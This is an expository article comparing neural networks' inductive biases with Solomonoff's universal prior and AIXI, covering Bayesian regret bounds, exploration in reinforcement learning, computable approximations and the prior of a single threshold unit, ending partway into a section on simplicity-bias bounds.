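# How the inductive biases of neural networks compare with universal priors in reinforcement learning and gradient-based learning

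## Priors, inductive biases and the learners being compared

The inductive bias of a learning system is whatever makes it favour one hypothesis over another when both fit the data. Theorists of ideal learning express this bias as a probability distribution, called a prior. One example is the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which gives weight to every computable hypothesis and more weight to those with shorter programs. Marcus Hutter later based AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner, on this prior. Artificial neural networks have no such explicit prior. Their bias arises from their design, starting state and training procedure, and researchers have to characterise it through proofs and experiments. How similar the two kinds of bias are also bears on whether a trained network, particularly a language model, can do the work of a purpose-built learning algorithm.

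### Why data never settle a prediction

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of bowls of oatmeal that differ in only three respects: hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. Someone has tried six of the eight possible kinds and found none tasty. There are four ways to label theKinds not yet tried as tasty or not, and all four agree with the six tastings, so the tastings cannot help a learner choose among them. Whichever labelling it outputs is right about both remaining kinds under one possible truth, right about one of them under two, and wrong about both under one.

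A learner that predicts anything relies on something besides the data. This is called bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). The term is neutral and covers both knowledge of the domain and a preference for simple rules.

An inductive bias can rule out some solutions entirely, as when someone fitting a curve to points allows only straight lines. It can also allow many solutions but prefer some of them, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) calls a soft inductive bias. For example, the person could allow high-degree polynomials but penalise each coefficient, with larger penalties for higher powers. If the points lie on a line, the fit is a line, because higher terms would add to the penalty without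 improving the fit. If the points curve, the fit uses higher terms too. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with an unpenalised one and with a plain quadratic, on three problems of differing complexity and with varying amounts of data. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both throughout.

A Bayesian prior is the most explicit form of soft bias. It assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data arrive, and a critic can inspect and dispute those probabilities. This is much harder with a neural network, which is a function built from layers of simple units and governed by adjustable numbers called weights. A large network has billions of weights. Choosing the starting weights at random defines a prior over functions, as Wilson points out, but only indirectly, and nobody can read that prior off the architecture.

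Training then adds its own bias. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a sample of the data, computes how the loss changes with each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a model with two weights, a and b, predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, and the only training example is the input (1, 1) with the target 2. Every pair with a + b = 2 fits, but the fitting pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) predict 2, 1 and 0 for the new input (1, 0). Gradient descent on the squared error changes a and b by equal amounts at every step, so from (0, 0) it ends at (1, 1), the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squares. From (1, 0) it would end at (1.5, 0.5) instead, so the preference depends on where training starts. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, cite a general result by Zhang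 and colleagues that, in linear regression with at least as many features as examples, SGD picks the smallest-norm solution among those that fit perfectly. Researchers call such a bias implicit because it results from the training procedure without anyone having specified it, even in this linear case, where a theorem states exactly what the bias is.

### The Bayesian mixture and the price of ignorance

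To compare learners, we need to measure the loss that results from using a given prior. Consider a predictor that receives a sequence of bits one at a time and assigns probabilities to 0 and 1 before seeing each one. Its log-loss on a bit is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the bit that occurred. The loss is one bit when p is 1/2, two bits when p is 1/4, and zero when p is 1. Since the probabilities of successive bits multiply, the total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability the predictor assigned to the whole sequence.

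Now take a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, …, each of which is such a predictor, and give each a positive prior weight wᵢ (unrelated to the weights of a network) so that the weights sum to 1. The Bayesian mixture assigns to a sequence the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities:

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

The predicted probability of the next bit is ξ of the sequence with that bit added, divided by ξ of the sequence so far. This is again a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, but each hypothesis's weight is now proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data already seen. This update is Bayes' rule, and it shrinks the weights of hypotheses that predicted badly.

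Let μ be the true hypothesis and w its prior weight. The sum above contains the term w·μ(x), and no term in it is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x).

Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the inequality round:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w).

The left side of the inequality is the total loss of the mixture, and the right side is the total loss of the true hypothesis plus a constant. Sterkenburg (2026) gives this two-line proof in *Solomonoff induction* and stresses how strong the result is. The bound holds on every individual sequence, not just on average, and the constant does not depend on the sequence's length. The proof never uses the assumption that μ is true, so the same inequality holds for every hypothesis on the list, including whichever one turns out best in hindsight. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) also interprets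 the bound this way. The loss a learner incurs beyond that of one that knew the truth from the start is called regret.

With 1,024 hypotheses and equal weights, w is 1/1,024 and the total regret is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, or a hundredth of a bit per prediction over a thousand predictions. The regret reaches the full 10 bits if the hypotheses are the 1,024 possible patterns of ten bits, each repeated for ever. Half of the patterns begin with 0 and half with 1, so the mixture gives the first bit probability 1/2 and loses one bit. The same happens for each of the next nine bits. Only one pattern then remains, and the loss stays at exactly 10 bits. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) gives the general rule for finite classes, that the regret need not exceed the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Doubling the number of hypotheses raises this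 bound by one bit. With an unequal prior, the bound depends on which hypothesis is true. The regret is at most one bit if the true hypothesis has weight 1/2, and at most twenty bits if it has weight 2⁻²⁰.

However, the guarantee is only relative to the hypotheses on the list. If they all predict badly, the mixture may too, and there is no bound on how much worse it predicts than a hypothesis left off the list.

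The same logarithm appears in a theorem about ordinary training on independent examples, which Wilson uses to argue that classical theory can account for large networks. For any prior P over hypotheses fixed before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of every hypothesis h exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)). For a hypothesis with prior probability 1/1,024, a thousand examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about seven percentage points. Wilson chooses a prior that favours compressible hypotheses, which gives guarantees for very large models that compress well. But a prior that favoured complicated hypotheses would give them equally strong guarantees. This fits a complaint by Sterkenburg and colleagues that calling a network's implicit bias "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the world look like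 the application of a familiar principle.

No fixed rule for predicting from data succeeds on every problem; for each rule there is a problem on which it fails and some other rule succeeds. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. The theorem covers all problems of sorting cases into two classes, and shows that every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right when averaged uniformly over all possible labellings. The mixture bound leads to the same conclusion, since a uniform prior over all 2ⁿ sequences of n bits gives a loss of n bits, the same as blind guessing. The theorem does not imply that all learners are equally good on the problems people meet. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the uniform average amounts to assuming a world in which the past carries no information about the future. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about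 the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the uniform distribution a tool and does not advocate it as a description of reality. He insists, though, that without some assumption about which problems occur, nobody can justify picking the method that did best on held-out data over the one that did worst. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that trained networks compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets far below the size that random labels would need, so real problems are very unlike uniform draws. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued on theoretical grounds for one universal bias towards compressible structure, which is still an assumption about the world, though a mild one.

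### Four kinds of learner

The ideal Bayesian is the mixture computed exactly. For a few classes of hypotheses, this is easy. To predict a coin of unknown bias, Genewein and colleagues use a classical estimator that needs only two counters. After n tosses with h heads, the probability of heads is (h + ½)/(n + 1), so three heads in four tosses give 0.7. This formula is the exact mixture over all possible biases under a particular prior. For most rich classes, the calculation requires far too much computation, and for the universal prior no program can carry it out exactly.

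An explicit learning algorithm, such as the coin estimator, is a written procedure with its own update rule. Many of the relevant ones come from reinforcement learning, where a learner acts and receives rewards. Theorists usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for MDPs, keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the entry for the previous state and action part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state.

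A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the reward of the action it took. The agent therefore needs to explore, which means taking actions for what they may reveal and not only for the reward they seem to offer. Regret in this setting is how much less reward the agent gets than one that knew the best policy from the start. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 50%. Each pull of the second costs 0.1 of a payout on average, so a learner that settles on it after a few unlucky pulls of the first will have lost about 100 payouts after a thousand pulls. The mixture bound does not prevent this by itself, because good predictions about the machine the learner keeps playing give no information about the other.

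A network trained by SGD learns by changing its weights, and once training stops it computes a fixed function. The most important design at present is the transformer, a network for sequences in which each position gathers information from other positions (only earlier ones, in most language models), and the content determines how much each of them contributes. A language model is usually a transformer trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and the context window is the longest input that a single pass can take.

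The last learner is such a language model with its weights frozen. Its answers to a new case often improve when its input includes a few solved examples. This is called in-context learning, or in-context reinforcement learning when the input holds past actions and their rewards. Because the weights don't change, the adaptation must happen in the computation over the input. One explanation treats ordinary text as a mixture of very many tasks, so that training on it amounts to meta-training. Meta-training repeatedly draws a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the weights to lower the log-loss. The data then follow a mixture over tasks, and Genewein and colleagues review the proof that the predictor with the lowest expected log-loss on them is the Bayesian mixture, with the frequencies of the tasks as the prior. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026)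 describes the outcome as amortised inference, meaning that training does the demanding Bayesian computation in advance and a forward pass delivers the result. However, the proof concerns the best possible predictor, and a real network may fall short of it.

### Expressing, preferring, finding

Claims that a network "can" or "cannot" learn something often conflate three questions. The first is whether any setting of the weights computes the required function. For example, Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor without memory, whose output at each step ignores the earlier symbols, cannot match the Bayesian mixture over two coins of different bias. The mixture's prediction depends on the tosses so far, so a memoryless predictor fails however flexible it is otherwise and however long it trains.

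Another question is which function training produces when many fit the data. "Preference" here refers only to that outcome. In an experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss at length, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image-recognition networks on a standard set of images after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also classified new images well, and switching off the usual safeguards against overfitting made the results only slightly worse. The functions these networks can represent therefore include pure memorisation, and SGD can find such functions. Their success on new images must then come from which of the fitting functions training selects, together with the structure of real images.

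Even if some weights solve a task, SGD may never get near them when it starts from ordinary initial weights and has a feasible amount of data. Genewein and colleagues list convergence, the condition that training reaches a suitable solution, separately from the condition that the network can represent one.

An ideal Bayesian learner can express any hypothesis with positive prior probability, prefers hypotheses according to that probability, and finds its predictions by computing a sum. Expression, preference and search are hard to separate in a neural network, because SGD affects both which solution training reaches and whether it reaches one. A low test score can result from a failure in any of the three, and proving that suitable network weights exist rules out only a failure of expression.

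## The universal prior and what it guarantees in prediction and reinforcement learning

A Bayesian mixture predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis on its list, but this is of little use if every hypothesis on the list is bad. Solomonoff addressed this by listing every computable hypothesis. The easiest way to construct his prior is to run random programs.

### Random programs as a prior

A universal machine is a computer that can simulate any other computer, given a suitable program. Take one that reads its program bit by bit and writes its output bit by bit, never erasing what it has written, and toss a fair coin for each bit of the program. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program p is 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Solomonoff's prior for a sequence x is the probability that the output begins with x:

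M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

Each program in the sum ends at the last bit the machine has read when it finishes writing x, so the sum counts no sequence of coin tosses twice.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that prints zeros forever has 20 bits. M then gives any run of zeros, however long, a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, while a fair coin gives a thousand zeros a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Most thousand-bit sequences have no program much shorter than themselves, and M gives them roughly the same probability as a fair coin would.

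*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) predicts the next bit after x by dividing M of the extended sequence by M(x). This is Bayes' rule applied to programs. Programs whose output contradicts the data are eliminated, and the others keep weights proportional to 2^(−ℓ(p)). Some programs output nothing more after x, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, but they can be rescaled to sum to one.

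Nobody can compute M exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has written nothing for a long time will ever write again. Running more programs for longer gives estimates of M(x) that rise towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, so its estimates can rise or fall. Sterkenburg proves that no procedure approximates these predictions steadily from below, so a user cannot be sure that the latest estimate is better than the one before.

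### The bound on prediction error

Let μ be a computable source of data and K(μ) the length of its shortest program. Its weight in the mixture is about 2^(−K(μ)), so the regret bound for mixtures limits the total excess log-loss to K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in the units of the natural logarithm. In those units the squared difference between two distributions never exceeds the expected excess loss from using one in place of the other. Solomonoff's convergence theorem follows:

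Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | past) − μ(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The inner sum runs over the possible next symbols a, the expectation is over pasts that μ generates, and the outer sum runs over every time step of the infinite sequence. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total squared error is at most 693. Any step on which M is wrong by 0.1 or more about some symbol adds at least 0.01 to the total, so on average there are at most about 69,300 such steps, though the theorem doesn't limit when they occur.

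If the sequence is deterministic, a learner that always guesses the likelier bit makes at most K mistakes, where K is the sequence's complexity in bits. It makes a mistake only when the bit that occurs had probability at most 1/2, so each mistake adds at least one bit of log-loss, and the total loss cannot exceed K bits.

All of this depends on the choice of universal machine. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. If the translator is 10,000 bits long, the bound rises by up to 6,931. The increase per prediction goes to zero as the sequence grows, but over the first thousand predictions the new bound of 7,624 is vacuous, because the squared error on each step is at most 2 and the total therefore can't exceed 2,000.

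### The dispute over the word "universal"

Grau-Moya and colleagues write that Solomonoff induction "arguably solved the century-old induction problem". Critics ask what the prior is universal over and what drawbacks come with that universality.

The most familiar difficulty is the choice of machine. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, treats most theoretical results as largely independent of that choice, but grants that the constant can be large for short strings and can matter in practice. Sterkenburg points out that the difference in complexity per symbol vanishes if we fix two machines and then let the sequence grow, but can be arbitrarily large if we fix the sequence and then pick the machines. People with data to predict are in the second situation. Even in the limit, any two of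 these priors disagree forever on some sequences, although each converges to the truth with probability one on every computable source.

No computable predictor can give the same guarantee. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows this by constructing, for any computable predictor, a program that runs the predictor on the sequence so far and then outputs the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong. The program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences, such as a thousand random bits followed by endless zeros. Legg adds that, beyond a moderate complexity, Gödel's incompleteness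 theorem prevents mathematics from settling every question about powerful predictors.

Sterkenburg builds on a similar argument that Hilary Putnam used against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963. Sterkenburg considers two demands on a universal method: it should eventually predict every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method can meet both, and Solomonoff's construction doesn't solve the problem. A computer can approximate M from below, and M covers everything that can be approximated this way, but the predictions drawn from M can't be approximated from below. Sterkenburg therefore concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

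He also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. The proof of the convergence theorem needs every hypothesis to have some positive weight, but it doesn't need short programs to have more. Grau-Moya and colleagues had a practical purpose, but they prove a result that fits this reading. The prior stays universal, under mild conditions, when other distributions over programs replace the fair coin. In the small programming language they used to generate training data for networks, such a change made interesting programs 137 times as common. Two priors can thus share the guarantee and still favor very different hypotheses on any realistic amount of data.

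Defenders of the universal prior can accept much of this, and the careful ones already state the claim in relative terms. Grau-Moya and colleagues call M essentially the best universal predictor "given a choice of reference" machine. The logarithm in the bound also keeps the damage from a wrong ranking of hypotheses limited and temporary. This is a good answer for prediction, but it fails when the learner has to act.

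### AIXI and the limits of its optimality

At each step an agent takes an action a and receives an observation and a reward r, which together form a percept e. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept after any history h of actions and percepts. AIXI weights the computable environments by simplicity:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts | actions), summed over environments ν.

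It then plans as though ξ were the true environment. The value of an action is

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ)·r + γ · max Q(hae, a′)],

where the sum runs over possible percepts e and the maximum over next actions a′. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor 1 − γ keeps values in the same range. As Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it, AIXI takes the action

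aₜ = argmax Q(h, a).

The recursion expands into a tree of every possible future, in which the agent updates its weights after each imagined percept. AIXI can therefore value an action for the information it would reveal.

No other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses that AIXI is optimal in this precise sense, and that another agent may do better in any particular environment.

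A Bayesian agent can predict everything it sees correctly and still miss half of the available reward. For example, slot machine A pays 0.5 on every pull, machine B pays either 1 every time or nothing ever, and γ is 0.9. If the prior probability that B pays is 0.2, pulling B once and then keeping the better machine is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56, which is more than the 0.5 from A, so the agent tries B. If the prior probability is 0.05, the same plan is worth only about 0.48, so the agent pulls A. Pulling A reveals nothing about B, so the probability stays at 0.05 and the agent never tries B. If B does pay, the agent forgoes half of the available reward on every pull.

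*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a universal prior can cause the same failure. For any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ, we can define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from π. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. A new prior with weight 1/2 on the hell environment and ε/2 on ξ still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is still universal. As long as the agent follows π, the two components predict the same percepts, so no evidence can shift their relative weights. The expected future reward from departing from π is at most ε/(1 + ε), so AIXI follows π as long as the expected future reward from following π exceeds ε.

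Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With ε = 0.01, AIXI keeps following π and gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half right. This prior requires only a small change of machine. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, running the original machine on the dogmatic one takes about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or seven here. In pure prediction, seven extra bits would add at most 4.9 to the bound on total squared error.

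Their other example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a finite lifetime. The first bits of the random program scramble the agent's actions, one bit for each step of its life. Since those bits are fair coin tosses, the agent's percepts during its lifetime do not depend on its actions, so every policy is optimal.

These constructions undermine the known optimality results for AIXI in the class of all computable environments. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward under a universal prior. If the universal machine that defines the prior is chosen suitably, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property.

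Leike and Hutter acknowledge that dogmatic machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory criterion for a natural one. One could require short translators to and from a reference machine, but that leaves open which reference machine to choose. A machine with a simple dogma can still meet this requirement because it needs only a short translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later adapted the construction to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

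This failure can be avoided in some settings. If the agent maximizes only its next reward, the possibility of later punishment doesn't affect its actions, and AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in ergodic MDPs, where no action permanently cuts the agent off from any state, if their planning horizon grows without limit.

### Exploration as a repair

An agent can avoid the trap in the slot-machine example by sampling from its posterior. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment over one planning horizon, and then draws again. If the prior probability that B pays is 0.05, each draw has a 5% chance of selecting the hypothesis that B is the better machine. The agent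 therefore tries B after twenty draws on average, and one pull shows whether B pays.

Leike and colleagues prove that, with Thompson sampling, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, including the class of all computable environments. They give no rate of convergence, and think that concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends adding Thompson sampling to AIXI as a remedy for bad priors.

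However, this guarantee compares the agent only with the best policy from its present history onwards. An agent in an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal, since nothing it could do now would help. Regret includes the loss from entering the trap, because an agent that knew the environment would have avoided it. An agent might have to choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 on every later step and the other to no reward ever, with no clue which is which. Whatever its rule for choosing, in one of the two possible worlds it has at least an even chance of picking the wrong door and losing 1 unit of reward on every later step. No algorithm can therefore keep average regret low in both worlds. To prove that regret grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues assume recoverability, which means roughly that the agent can always make up for its earlier mistakes.

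Randomness also matters for a stronger kind of convergence. Kim and Lee cite Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, gets within less than 1/4 of the optimal value in the long run, with probability one, in every computable environment. Kim and Lee show that a randomised agent can get arbitrarily close, under an assumption explained below.

Part of their result concerns Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions, whereas AIXI searches the whole tree of possible ones. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes how Self-AIXI keeps a Bayesian mixture of policies and reweights them by how well each has predicted the agent's past actions. For each available action, the agent estimates the reward that would follow if it then behaved as the mixture predicts, and it takes the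 action with the highest estimate. Each choice improves a little on the predicted behaviour, and the improved behaviour becomes the data for later predictions.

Catt and colleagues' original proof that Self-AIXI reaches AIXI's performance relied on an unproven assumption, that the agent's own policy belonged to the class of policies in the mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) objects that they never constructed such a class. The requirement that the mixture contain the agent's policy, called the grain of truth, is circular because the policy itself depends on the mixture. Theorists can meet it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about random programs that may also consult the oracle.

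Kim and Lee assume a grain of truth and add random exploration. At each step, the agent picks a random action with a small probability τ. Every action therefore has at least a minimum chance of being tried, so the agent eventually discovers any error about the consequences of an action it had neglected. With this change, Kim and Lee prove that Self-AIXI ends up within any chosen tolerance of the optimal value, without an additional assumption that Catt and colleagues needed.

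They prove the same for a new agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment and applies Bayesian prediction directly to its own future reward. AIQI records how much reward followed earlier actions over a fixed number of steps, uses a mixture of predictors to forecast the same quantity for each available action, and usually picks the action with the highest forecast. For a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, their theorem allows a random action on at most one step in a thousand and requires the agent to predict rewards over 66 steps, in increments no larger than 0.001.

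Before this, every agent with a proof of optimality in general environments had used an explicit world model, so the theorem separates universal prediction from planning. It doesn't make universal agents practical. The result gives no convergence rate, and like the theorem on Thompson sampling, it ignores losses from traps the agent has already entered. AIQI can also fail when it learns from another agent's behaviour, because if the data come from a bad policy, it picks the action that would be best if that policy then continued. AIXI finds an optimal policy from such data whenever any agent can.

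### What most reinforcement learning theory assumes

Most reinforcement learning theory, unlike the work described here, does not use a universal prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that an agent meant for a vast range of environments cannot rely on simplifications such as the Markov property, and that guarantees are hard to prove without them. Most theorists therefore keep the Markov assumption and restrict the class of environments, usually to MDPs with S states and A actions.

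In a finite MDP, an agent can summarise everything it has seen in a table that records, for each state and action, the number of visits, the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state (Zighem and Vie, 2026, *Position*). With 50 states and four actions, the table has 200 rows of 52 numbers and never grows. AIXI has to keep its entire history, because in some computable environment the current reward may depend on the agent's first action.

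A Bayesian can put a prior on the entries of the table. The usual choice for transitions is the Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to starting each count above zero. If three possible next states each start with a count of one and are then reached 5, 2 and 0 times, their predicted probabilities are 6/10, 3/10 and 1/10. Zighem and Vie credit Strens (2000) and Dearden and colleagues (1998) with proposing Dirichlet priors for transitions and Gaussian priors for rewards. Leike and colleagues instead describe the 1998 work as a model-free method that keeps distributions over action values.

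The Dirichlet prior makes updating trivial, and an agent that uses it learns quickly when the prior suits the problem. But the prior usually treats every state and action separately, so in a building with a hundred identical corridors, the agent has to learn each one afresh. A universal prior would favour the short program that describes a single corridor and repeats it. The Dirichlet prior also gives no weight to environments with hidden state. Planning the ideal amount of exploration still takes a great deal of computation even for small MDPs, so practical agents often use Thompson sampling here too.

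Other theorists use no prior and seek a guarantee that holds in every MDP of a given size. UCB-VI, which Azar, Osband and Munos published in 2017, is a standard example for tasks that restart after H steps. It keeps the same counts and, before each episode, works backwards from the last step to estimate the value of every action in every state. It adds a bonus to each estimate, and the bonus shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, no estimate falls below the true optimal value. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Either that action is good or its estimate was too high, in which case trying it raises its count and lowers its bonus. This keeps the agent from favoring a bad action for long or continuing to neglect a good one because of early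 bad luck.

For large T, the regret of UCB-VI after T total steps is at most of the order of √(HSAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. With H = 10, S = 20 and A = 4, this is 80,000 after eight million steps, or 0.01 per step. Doubling the number of states doubles the number of steps needed for the same average. The guarantee does not depend on a prior, and because the environment restarts, the effects of a mistake end with the episode. But the bound becomes useless when the state space is large, even if a very short program generates the whole environment. An agent with thirty on-off sensors, for example, faces about a billion possible states.

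Exploration and prediction are different standards, so matching UCB-VI on small MDPs does not bring a network closer to Solomonoff's ideal, and a network that predicts like a universal mixture may still explore poorly.

### Computable stand-ins

The most direct way to get a computable version of M is to truncate it. Grau-Moya and colleagues limit program length, the number of steps each program may run and output length. As these limits grow, the truncated prior rises towards M. Sterkenburg objects that this kind of approximation means very little, because for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and limits that make the truncated prior exactly that predictor. With any finite limits, the truncated prior also lacks the universal reliability that made M attractive. It is a particular learner whose merits depend on how well its bias fits the data.

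Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior instead weights programs by running time as well as length, and each doubling of a program's running time roughly halves its weight. Very slow programs then contribute so little that a computer can leave them out and still approximate the prior to within any desired error. *The New AI* proposes a version of AIXI with the speed prior in place of M. The speed prior adds the assumption that the world's data come from processes that are quick to compute.

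Context tree weighting excludes most hypotheses so that the calculation is exact and fast. It assumes that the probability of the next bit depends on at most the last D bits, and that how many of them matter can depend on their values. Each hypothesis is a tree that splits on the last bit, then the one before, and so on, and each leaf has its own unknown probability that the next bit is 1. There are 458,330 such trees for D = 5, and each further level roughly squares the number.

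The algorithm computes the mixture over all of them without listing any. For each context s, a string of recent bits, it applies the two-counter coin estimator to the bits that have followed s, which gives a probability C(s) for those bits. It then combines the contexts from the longest to the shortest:

P(s) = ½ · C(s) + ½ · P(0s) · P(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the two contexts that reach one bit further back. At the maximum depth P(s) is simply C(s). The first half of the formula covers the trees that stop at s, and the second half covers those that branch again. P for the empty context is the full mixture probability of the sequence, and a new bit changes only D + 1 contexts, which means six updates for D = 5.

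Small trees get more weight, as in Solomonoff's prior. A tree that uses only the previous bit has weight 1/8, because it takes one decision to branch and two to stop, each with probability 1/2. If that tree is the true source, the mixture loses at most three bits from uncertainty about the tree, plus what it loses while estimating the probability of a 1 in each of the two contexts. This bias towards simplicity covers only one kind of structure, dependence on the last D bits. A short program generates the sequence in which 1s are separated by one 0, then two, then three and so on, and M would soon predict it. But once the gaps are longer than D, the D bits before each 1 are all 0s, and the mixture keeps predicting another 0.

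For action, *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) cites MC-AIXI-CTW, a 2011 agent by Joel Veness and colleagues that replaces both of AIXI's impossible calculations. The agent uses a version of context tree weighting, rather than a mixture over all environments, to predict the bits of each percept from recent percepts and actions. It then simulates a limited number of random futures from this model, rather than searching the full tree, and runs more simulations of actions that have looked promising or that it has rarely simulated. The same program learned several small games from experience alone, without knowing the rules in advance, including tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze. However, it has no guarantee in an environment where the reward depends on something further back than its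 context trees can reach.

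## Which functions an untrained network favours

Random weights define a prior over a neural network's functions much as random programs define Solomonoff's prior. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the map from a network's weights to the function it computes the parameter-function map. The prior probability P(f) of a function f is the chance that randomly drawn weights produce f. One can estimate it without any training by repeatedly drawing random weights, running the network on every possible input, and counting how often each pattern of outputs appears.

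### One threshold unit

A single threshold unit with two binary inputs outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 Boolean functions of them. Each function the unit can compute corresponds to a wedge in the three-dimensional space of w₁, w₂ and c. If these three values are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the angles of each wedge give the exact probability that the unit computes that function.

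| Functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 27.7% |
| x₁; x₂; not x₁; not x₂ | 4.8% |
| OR; NOR | 4.2% |
| One input and not the other (two functions), and their negations | 3.5% |
| AND; NAND | 1.5% |
| XOR; XNOR | 0 |

The two constant functions together have more than half of the prior probability. The network can't compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. To do so, c and w₁ + w₂ + c would both have to be zero or less, while w₁ + c and w₂ + c would both have to be positive. This is impossible because both pairs have the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c. XNOR, the negation of XOR, is impossible for the same reason, so the network can compute only 14 of the 16 functions.

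A universal prior gives XOR substantial weight because a very short program computes it. The threshold unit gives XOR zero weight, and a Bayesian mixture has no regret bound for a hypothesis with zero weight. Adding a hidden layer gives XOR some weight. The table also shows that OR is almost three times as likely as AND, although swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs and outputs turns one into the other. This difference has nothing to do with simplicity, and the two functions would be equally likely if the inputs were −1 and 1.

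### The simplicity-bias bound

In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis derived a bound for maps in general. Feed random inputs to a map, and the probability of an output x satisfies

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(x) + b),

where K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on x.

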